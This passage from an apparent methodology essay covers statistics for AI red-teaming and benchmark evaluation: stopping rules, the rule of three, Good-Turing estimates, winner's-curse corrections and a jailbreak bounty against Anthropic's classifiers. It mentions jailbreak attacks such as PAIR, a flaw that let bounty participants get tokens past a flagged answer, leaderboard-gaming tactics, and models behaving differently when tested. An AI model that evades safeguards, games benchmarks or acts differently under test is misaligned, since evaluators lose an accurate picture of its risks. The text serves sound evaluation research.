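The timing of the second check also matters. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Claude models and afterwards gave every apparent success to a panel of five judge models, four of which had to agree. One attack, PAIR, rewrites its prompt over up to 12 rounds in eight parallel conversations and stops when its own scoring model accepts a response. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes, compared with 55.2% for an attack that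 rewords the request once without searching. We would expect this pattern if a long search accumulates grader errors. But the attacks also elicit different kinds of response, and the confirmation rates depend partly on the panel's strictness, since its members individually accepted between 20.0% and 66.5% of the results they saw.

PAIR made 4,346 searches against Claude Opus 4.8, and the panel confirmed 333 successes, which implies that it rejected about 1,800 other results. Franco's success rate of 7.66% counts those 1,800 searches as failures. Many of them may have stopped on a false alarm with attempts left that could have produced a real success, so they are better treated as censored. Franco accepts that the reported rates are lower bounds, because the panel never saw the responses that the scoring model missed. A team can avoid the early stops by running the second check during the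 search and, when it rejects a result, resuming without resetting the attempt count.

Some responses can't be graded, for example because the provider cut them off or the call returned an error. Noumi and colleagues found that testing software often records these as failed attacks. They expect real successes to be over-represented among them, since a harmful answer is more likely to trigger a block partway through. If that is right, a run will continue past an unrecorded success, and the model will seem to have resisted attacks for longer than it did. Recording such attempts as ungraded lets a reader calculate the estimate twice, first counting them all as failures, then counting the first of them as the success that ended the run.

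## Deciding when to end a run that has found nothing

If a run is set to stop at its first success and no attempt succeeds, the evaluator has to decide how many failures are enough to end it. That number depends on the success rate she wants to rule out, so a general safeguard for rare successes, like the one in AISI's optstop, can't determine it.

### The rule of three

The chance that n independent attempts are all clean, meaning free of harmful outputs, is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence looks for the p at which that chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean run even less likely:

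n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations. They advised using it when n is above 30.

If 100 attempts find nothing, we can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 attempts, because the probability of finding nothing in n attempts at that rate is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3/n, while the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

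The evaluator can end a run with no successes whenever she likes, as long as she calculates the upper limit on the success rate, p, from the attempts she made. If p is 1%, she can wrongly claim that it is lower only after 299 failed attempts in a row, which happens less than 5% of the time however she decides when to stop. The choice of when to stop can cause problems once an attempt has succeeded.

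### Extending after a harmful output

A plan that allows no harmful outputs can fail good models. A model with p = 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still fails a 299-attempt test 26% of the time. An evaluator who sees one harmful output may therefore look up how many attempts she would need if she allowed one. She extends the run to the required 473 attempts, sees no more harmful outputs, and reports that p is below 1%.

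Each plan alone passes a 1% model at most 5% of the time. Used in sequence, they give the model two ways to pass:

- no harmful output in 299 attempts: 0.99²⁹⁹ = 5.0%
- one in the first 299 and none in the next 174: 299 · 0.01 · 0.99²⁹⁸ · 0.99¹⁷⁴ = 2.6%

The real error rate is 7.6%, and it rises further if she is willing to extend again.

| Harmful outputs allowed | Attempts needed | 1% model passes, this plan alone | 1% model passes, after extending this far | 0.1% model passes, this plan alone |
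|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5.0% | 9.3% | 97% |

She can avoid the problem by planning the extension. For example, she could pass the model if the first 349 attempts are clean, or if they include one harmful output and she then sees no more up to attempt 515. This plan passes a model that gives harmful outputs on 1% of attempts 5% of the time, and one that does so on 0.1% of attempts 91% of the time. For the 0.1% model, it takes about 380 attempts on average, compared with about 460 for the plan that allows one harmful output in 473 attempts. If she can't say in advance how often she might extend, she needs an e-value instead.

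Restarting the count after each harmful output is much worse, because a developer who keeps going until he has 299 clean attempts in a row will eventually get them. At p = 1%, this takes only about 1,900 attempts on average.

### Testing again after a fix

Developers have a better excuse for starting again when they have fixed the problem that ended the last run. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered this case for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (situations that require a shutdown). That takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the software failed on one, the engineers would have to fix the fault, and some people proposed repeating the same test on the fixed software.

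Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the evidence from an early failure, which suggests that the software may be poor in general. Their Bayesian alternative starts with every failure rate equally plausible, keeps the old demands in the count and gives no credit for the fix. One failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 6,635. The fixed software must therefore handle another 5,635 without failing if the failure came on demand 1,000, or another 2,033 if it came on the last planned demand.

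Littlewood and Wright's 99% is a Bayesian probability. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the fix changes nothing, the software has a 1.6% chance of passing either the first test or the one extension. They also leave out the possibility that a fix creates new faults. This matters more for AI models, because fixing a jailbreak often means retraining the model, which can change its behaviour on unrelated requests. The old clean attempts are then little evidence about the new model. A cautious evaluator would discard them but still count the failure, as if it had come on the first attempt. In the reactor case that would mean 6,634 new demands.

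### How much evidence a clean run carries

Ruling out a 1% rate at 95% confidence doesn't make a safe model twenty times as likely as an unsafe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a clean run by comparing an unsafe rate p with an acceptable rate, set at half of p because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. After n clean attempts, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

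((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 299 this is 0.22, so the clean run favours the acceptable rate by about 4.5 to 1. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts various standards require:

| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe model comes out clean less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
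| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How much evidence an evaluator needs before ending a run depends on the starting odds that the model is unsafe and on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and she starts at even odds, she needs those odds to fall by a factor of 100.

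AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet the first three standards for a failure rate of 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, even the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, with 2,100 prompts, meets only the weakest standard. Kaur argues, in reply to people who call safety benchmarks worthless, that they work well for common failures and badly for rare ones, and that anyone can calculate in advance which case applies.

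Kaur defines a procedure's evidential ceiling as the largest shift in the odds it can produce within its budget. Kaur takes 100,000 independent attempts as a feasible maximum. If the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean run of that length can't halve the odds, and Kaur concludes that evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

The formula is right, but evaluators choose the maximum. At one cent an attempt, the 138,629 attempts that would halve the odds at a rate of 1 in 100,000 cost about $1,400. Writing that many independent prompts, or finding a grader accurate enough to judge the responses, is much harder than paying for the attempts. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would raise about 14 false alarms in such a run.

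Kaur also says that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of p = 1%, the clean result has 1.4 times the weight on a logarithmic scale. But both results then favour the acceptable rate, the clean one by about 14 to 1 and the single harmful output by about 7 to 1, because an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs. The two results favour different rates only when harm is rarer. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, a clean result favours the acceptable rate by 1.3 to 1, and one harmful output favours the unsafe rate by 1.5 to 1.

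### Whether the search could have told the difference

The same calculation works for a search in which a red-teamer adapts her attacks, given the chance that the whole search succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a failed search cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, because the search would fail against an unsafe model 10% of the time and against an acceptable one 90% of the time. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much at an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

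If a search has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and an 85% chance against a safe one, one failed search cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third, and five failed searches cut them by a factor of less than eight. If the two chances are equal, a failed search is no evidence, so an attack with a high success rate can be useless for showing that a model is safe.

These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and a real team has to measure its own. To estimate the chance of success against an unsafe model, it needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. A team that has never tried its methods on one can't tell whether its search failed because the target is safe or because the methods are weak. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but hardly ever report how well their searches do against them. The chance of success against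 an acceptable model is even harder to estimate.

A control also misleads if the target behaves differently when tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. More attempts under the same conditions won't solve this problem.

### When attempts are related

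Kaur's table and the rule of three both assume independent attempts, but many benchmarks contain rewordings of a few basic requests. Suppose 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten rewordings each. The average rate is 1%, the templates' rates follow a Beta distribution, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. A run of the whole set then finds nothing 12% of the time, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent. Reducing that to 5% takes 43 templates, or 430 prompts.

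A common shortcut, which Kaur describes as approximate, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rewordings per template and ρ is their correlation. Here the divisor is 1.9, which leaves 158 effective prompts and an estimated 20% chance of a run that finds nothing. This overcorrects, but it is better than ignoring the correlation.

An evaluator can't estimate how correlated the results of a clean run are from the run itself, because all the results are the same. She has to estimate it from an earlier model that did fail, or from a finer score, such as how far each answer went towards helping. If she has neither, she should use many templates and few rewordings of each.

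Repeated responses to one prompt need the same care. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of those responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky, but not how often a user would see a harmful response.

The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A run on these benchmarks that finds nothing therefore sets no limit on the rate among users, though they could still be good tests of deliberate attacks, which may also look unlike ordinary use.

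### Whether new kinds of failure are still appearing

Many runs find a few failures early and then nothing new. A discovery curve, which plots the number of different kinds of failure found against the number of attempts, usually rises steeply and then flattens. Software testers use such curves for fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe a policy of stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than, say, ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes. That is a sensible way to limit spending, but a flat curve doesn't show how much risk is left.

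The Good–Turing estimate does, under some conditions. Suppose failure kind i appears with probability pᵢ on each attempt. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n attempts is n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the next attempt shows a kind not yet seen is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is almost the same when every kind is rare. So

chance that the next attempt finds a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (attempts)

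For example, a red team makes 1,000 attempts and gets 23 harmful outputs of seven kinds, which appear 9, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three kinds appear only once, so the next attempt has about a 0.3% chance of producing a new kind. Another 100 attempts would probably find nothing new, although they would produce two or three more harmful outputs of known kinds.

*The Statistical Compass (2026)* traces the use of rare counts to a 1943 study by Fisher, Corbet and Williams, who wanted to learn about animal species missing from their samples. Later statisticians treated Shakespeare's works as a sample and estimated how many words he knew but never used. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the estimator while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

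*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to beta testing. If the reports are a fair sample of users' experience, the estimate gives the chance that the next user will meet an unknown bug. When applied to a red team's attempts, it gives only the chance that the team's next attempt will find something new. The log must also keep every repeat, because merging duplicates makes every failure look as if it happened once.

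They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, which is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. An evaluator who wants a reliable limit needs a confidence interval around the estimate.

If a run has found no failures, the formula gives an unhelpful answer of zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this by counting all kinds of program behaviour as species, including harmless ones. The first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing it next is no greater than the chance of seeing some new kind of behaviour. A red team could sort the model's answers in the same way, for example into kinds of refusal and partial answer.

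If the attempts are independent, though, the rule of three is usually better for a clean run. If 12 kinds of harmless answer each appeared once in 1,000 attempts, Böhme's approach puts the chance of a harmful output at no more than about 1.2%, while the rule of three gives 0.3%. The count of new behaviours is more useful as a warning, since a team that keeps seeing new kinds of answer has not finished exploring.

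### An attacker who learns

Both methods use past attempts to estimate the next one's chance of success, so they fail when the attacker is improving. Suppose a red-teamer's first 900 attempts have no chance of success, but they teach her how a model's safeguards work, and each later attempt has a 2% chance. There is a 13% chance that her next 100 attempts all fail. After these 1,000 failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance of success, but her next attempt still has a 2% chance.

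The Good–Turing estimate can also mislead because attackers usually repeat what works. Kinds of successful attack that have been seen once are soon seen several times, so the estimate falls even if the attacker has learned nothing about the model's other weaknesses.

In 2018, Böhme tested the standard estimate of residual risk on AFL, a fuzzer that builds on its most productive inputs, and found it reasonably accurate. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz reported that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relies on them might need a campaign "orders of magnitude longer" to reduce the risk to the level she thinks she has reached. The paper proposes estimators that account for how the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs.

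For human or automated red-teamers, Kaur suggests counting an entire adaptive campaign as one attempt, however many prompts it contains. Repeating it means starting over with a different person or random seed and no knowledge shared between campaigns. This avoids overstating the evidence, but each data point takes a whole campaign. Five campaigns that find nothing show with 95% confidence only that a campaign succeeds less than 45% of the time.

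In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure the effort needed to misuse a model. They plot how many harmful requests each red-teamer gets the model to fulfil against the hours spent, then ask whether that much work would deter a novice attacker. They also continue the search after release, partly through public bounties, because new attackers and methods keep appearing. Ending a run that has found nothing then means deciding to release the model for now, with a plan for responding if someone breaks it.

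### Longer attempts instead of more attempts

More attempts won't help an agent that keeps running out of tokens, because they all stop at the same limit. Raising the limit can help a lot. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to tasks that take about 14 hours.

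In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks and compared two ways of using more tokens. They first raised the token limit on a single attempt. They then split the raised limit among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain from the longer attempt | Gain from splitting it into ten |
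|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

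HealthBench gives partial credit, so for the last column McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above a cut-off as a success. Even so, someone who had only lengthened the attempts would have concluded that more computing power doesn't help on medical questions. Splitting the budget can also lower scores. Three of the newer models solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short attempts than with one long one.

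Evaluators can often tell from how failed attempts ended whether to raise the budget or start a new attempt. On TerminalBench, when models got no feedback on their answers, 34.5% of attempts used their whole budget, so a larger one might help. On HealthBench, every attempt without feedback ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. A larger budget would only produce more repetition there, but a new attempt might go differently.

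She also needs a rule for when to stop raising the limit. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelled off if, over the last doubling of tokens, it rose at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, going from half the limit to the full limit adds only 0.3 points. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

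This rule is very sensitive to chance. With five attempts at each of the 71 tasks, two late successes are enough for a curve to count as still rising. On FrontierMath, which has 12 tasks, one is enough. A flat curve there is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, seeing no late successes in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

Extending a run also brings diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size can take up to twice as many tokens as the last.

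### Extending budgets fairly

An evaluator who raises the limit only for the model that did badly gives that model an easier test. She should set the highest limit and the rule for reaching it before the run, and apply both to every model in the comparison, including older ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. AISI found that recent progress in hacking looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

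Within a run, an evaluator should extend every attempt that hit the limit, not just those that seemed close to success. If she extends only the promising ones, the score won't measure performance at either the original limit or the extended one.

An evaluator can get the scores for all the smaller limits from one long run by checking which attempts had succeeded by each point. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for security agents, with a limit on cost, and doesn't tell the agents the limit. This matters because an agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may plan differently from one that knows it has 2 million. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents can check their remaining time and tokens at any point. Scoring their long runs at an earlier point wouldn't show what they would have done with a smaller budget, so each limit would need its own run.

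Limits for different models also need a common unit. Attempts with equal token counts can differ greatly in cost, because providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and much less for text it has recently read before. *Agent in a Bottle* therefore counts each output token as two units and each cached input token as a tenth of a unit. An attempt with 1 million new input tokens, 10 million cached ones and 1 million output tokens uses 4 million units, compared with 12 million raw tokens. A limit on raw tokens would stop an agent that rereads a long history much sooner than one that spends the same amount of money on writing.

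## Interpreting results when many people run the evaluation

A run with a fixed length and no interim looks can still mislead if it is one of many and readers see only some of them. If 20 teams independently test a true null hypothesis, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If 20 teams each make 100 attempts at a task with a 50% success rate, the highest score will average about 59%.

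The distortion is proportionally larger for rare outputs. Suppose 20 teams each make 100 attempts to get a harmful output that the model produces 1% of the time. The highest rate among the teams will average 3.2%, and the lowest will almost always be zero. A critic and a developer can then draw opposite conclusions, each citing a properly conducted run.

Readers can correct for this only if they can find the denominator, which is everything that people tried and not just what they reported.

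| Situation | Denominator | Can a reader recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that pool everything | All attempts by all teams | Yes, from the teams' logs |
| Independent teams that publish selectively | All attempts by all teams, including unpublished ones | Rarely, unless the teams registered their runs beforehand |
| One developer testing many variants of a model | The number of variants and the attempts on each | Only if the developer or the testing platform discloses it |
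| A crowd attacking one system | All the effort, including that of people who reported nothing | Roughly, if the host keeps usage logs |

Pooling published results doesn't correct the bias from selective publication. Suppose each of the 20 teams publishes only if it gets at least three harmful outputs in its 100 attempts. There is an 81% chance that at least one team publishes, and the published rates average 3.3%. Combining the published runs still gives about 3.3%, because the unpublished runs, which had lower rates, are left out.

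Knowing how many teams ran the test makes it much easier to estimate the overall success rate. If 20 teams ran it and two published three successes each, the other 18 must have had between zero and two each. The overall rate is then between 0.3% (6 in 2,000) and 2.1% (42 in 2,000).

### Existence claims and the number of users

If one team in 20 gets a harmful output and can reproduce it, that shows the model can produce the output, even if the team was singled out because it succeeded. The other 19 teams' failures only affect the estimate of how often the model produces it.

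Reproducing a success can take hundreds of retries when each attempt has a 0.01 probability of succeeding. It is still worth doing, because having 20 teams run the evaluation also gives the grader many more chances to mistake a failure for a success.

The number of people can also be part of the claim. "No user will get this output next month" is a claim about success within K attempts, where K is the number of relevant conversations all users will have that month. An output with a probability of one in a million per conversation has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million conversations, and is practically certain to appear in ten million. Thousands of people will also try after release, so for this claim it would be wrong to dismiss a success because it took thousands of people to get it.

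### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess, with a 50-point lead meaning that a model wins about 57% of comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants at once and could choose which one to release. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper's conference version reports that one provider tested 27 variants and then made a single model public, which ranked second.

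Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, tested the effect. They submitted the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but their figures are inconsistent. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

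LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the intervals around 1052 and 1069 overlap, and concludes that the gap is ordinary noise. It says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By its own calculation, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also argues that helping a company find its best model is good.

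The two sides are largely measuring different things. The best of 50 equally good variants scores on average 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points. If the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best score will be about 46 points above the average variant. About 44 of those points are a real difference and fewer than 3 are luck. In such a case, LMArena is right that the released model's rating is only slightly too high, and Singh and colleagues are right that a company with 50 variants has a large advantage over an equally capable company with one. Someone choosing a model to use can rely on the rating fairly well, but it is a poor way to judge which company builds better models on average.

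The real difference also only means that Arena's voters prefer the variant. It might be no better at anything else.

In an earlier reply, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that companies can still choose the highest-scoring variant and leave the other scores unpublished. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still allows several private variants, but it now marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

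Fresh votes remove the bias completely only if the score excludes the old ones. If 3,000 pre-release votes carry an 11-point bias, adding 2,000 unbiased votes reduces it to 6.6 points. Readers still can't tell how many variants were tested, because the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number.

### Correcting the winner's curse

The tendency of a winning score to be too high is called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate its size on public leaderboards. One of them is SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 models tested on 500 software engineering tasks at the time of their study. Their method works as follows:

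1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and rank all the models on them.
2. Record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.

The samples are smaller than the benchmark because the top models' scores differ by small amounts that may be luck, and using full-size samples would mean treating those gaps as real. In smaller samples the noise is larger than the gaps, so nearly equal models change places as they would on a fresh set of tasks.

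Two models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowers that to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues also used the samples to see how far each model's rank could move, and put 13 models in the leading group. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

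They checked the method by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

The best of 173 models scores only 0.9 points too high, even though the standard error of each score is about 1.8 points. With just 13 equally good models and independent results, the winner would score about 3 points too high. The error is smaller here partly because all the models face the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises every score together, so it doesn't help any one model win.

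The inflation shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it from 0.9 to 0.3 points would take about 4,500 tasks. The correction covers only the models on the leaderboard, so if a developer tried 30 variants in private and submitted the best, it leaves out the other 29.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice among variants. Developers often try many prompts with one model, then report the best prompt's score on the same questions they used to choose it. The paper's method, SIREN, freezes the list of candidate prompts and then splits a separate pool of questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the prompts and the other half to score them. It then averages the ten results.

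The tests of SIREN covered 11 models, using mathematics and law questions and two ways of searching for prompts. The winning prompt's score was too high by between 1.01 and 3.06 points on average, while SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08. With random search on the mathematics questions, the winning prompt's score correctly showed whether the new prompt beat the default in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

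This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value is the score that SIREN's own weighting rule would produce. At the setting used, the rule gives a prompt only about 10% more weight than one that scores 10 points lower, so SIREN comes close to averaging the whole list. A developer who deploys the best prompt should expect to score higher than this average.

Another of their baselines gives a fairer estimate of the winner's curse. They pick the single best prompt on one half of the questions and score it on the other half, again ten times. The winner's score exceeded this baseline by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. This bias is real and similar in size to the one on SWE-bench Verified, but much smaller than 3 points. Part of the gap may arise because using only half the questions sometimes leads to choosing a worse prompt.

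### Repeated submissions to one test set

Developers can also learn from a test set without seeing its answers. Suppose a competition has 10,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and reports the exact score of every submission. A developer submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, and each set scores close to 50%. She reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 1,000 sets for each question. The combined answers will score about 60% on the test, but the same method would still score about 50% on new questions.

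In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose showing participants a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and rounding it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, participants see their previous best again. With a margin of 2 points, most people who tried the random-guess attack would learn nothing after their first score.

The proof works because the mechanism reveals little information. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of η a participant can see at most about 1/η improvements, however many times she submits. That limits the number of different sequences of submissions she can make, and a large enough test set gives accurate scores for all of them at once. For k submissions and n test questions, the error of the best score shown is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With ordinary exact scores, the error can grow with the square root of k.

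Blum and Hardt's simplest version gives each team its own ladder, so it assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Using one ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead works without that assumption.

In practice, reuse seems to have done less harm than the theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites studies that built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and by 11% to 14% on the other, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because developers had overfitted to the old test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study that found little severe overfitting across more than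 100 Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly react to clear improvements over the best result so far, so they behave as if a ladder were in place.

Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protection extends to benchmarks that report many scores. A model that isn't the best overall may still be the best in one category, or under some weighting of the categories, which means that many more submissions reveal something new. They prove that the square-root growth returns even if the number of categories grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of submissions.

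They also attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten categories each. They submitted random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new record averages, in 49% of trials the combined system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard also revealed the category scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched in every category, this happened in 95% of trials.

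The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a normal developer makes, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary work. Organisers of safety evaluations often publish a separate score for each type of harm, though, so the Kaggle results may not apply to those evaluations.

### A crowd attacking one system

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran to test a new safeguard on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The safeguard consists of separate models that check the user's requests and Claude's answers and block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions.

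Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the safeguard blocked them at least three times. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the answers had to match that model's level of detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

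The denominator is the total effort, not the 113 reports, because people report mainly what they think has worked. Sharma and colleagues estimated that effort from usage logs. They divided the time into equal blocks, counted the blocks in which each participant used the system, and multiplied by the length of a block. To calibrate the estimate, they also asked participants how many hours they had worked, paying $50 for each response whatever the answer. The survey cost almost $3,000 in total, so they had fewer than 60 responses. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that it may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

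Participants found nothing in 3,242 hours, so by the rule of three, the rate of discovery is below about one in 1,080 hours, with 95% confidence. This treats all hours as equal, but the active participants worked only about 26 hours each on average. Forty people who work for 25 hours each may all start with the same ideas, and each has less time to build on what they learn than one expert working for 1,000 hours.

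Counting people avoids that assumption. If none of 183 active participants succeeded, then fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with a similar effort. Using all 405 invited people would lower the limit to 0.7%, but that would count more than 200 people who barely tried. Even the lower limit would not be very reassuring after release. If only 0.16% of attackers could find a universal jailbreak, 1,000 attackers would have an 80% chance of finding at least one, and they could share it with everybody else.

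One report from the bounty at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the safeguard had flagged an answer, and they didn't count it as a failure of the safeguard itself. Leaving it out is reasonable if the claim that the bounty found nothing is about the classifiers, but not if it is about the system participants were attacking, because one of them did break that system.

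The result also comes from an unusually strict version of the safeguard, which would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that refused far less, but the participants didn't attack that one.

### Combining evidence from several teams

The simplest way to combine results from several teams is to add up all the successes and all the attempts. This works if the teams tested the same model under similar conditions and report all their results. If some teams started or stopped because of the results, combining e-values is a safer way to test a claim. An e-value measures the evidence against the claim and stays valid no matter when a run stops.

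Suppose three teams test a developer's promise that p is at most 1%, and each bets on a rate of 5%, as in the earlier examples. Team A plans 60 attempts and gets three successes, for an e-value of 11.9. Team B gets two successes in 40 attempts and stops there because its observed rate is 5%. Its e-value is 5.2. Team C hears about these results and decides to check them. It gets one success in 60 attempts, for an e-value of 0.44. No team alone reaches the threshold of 20.

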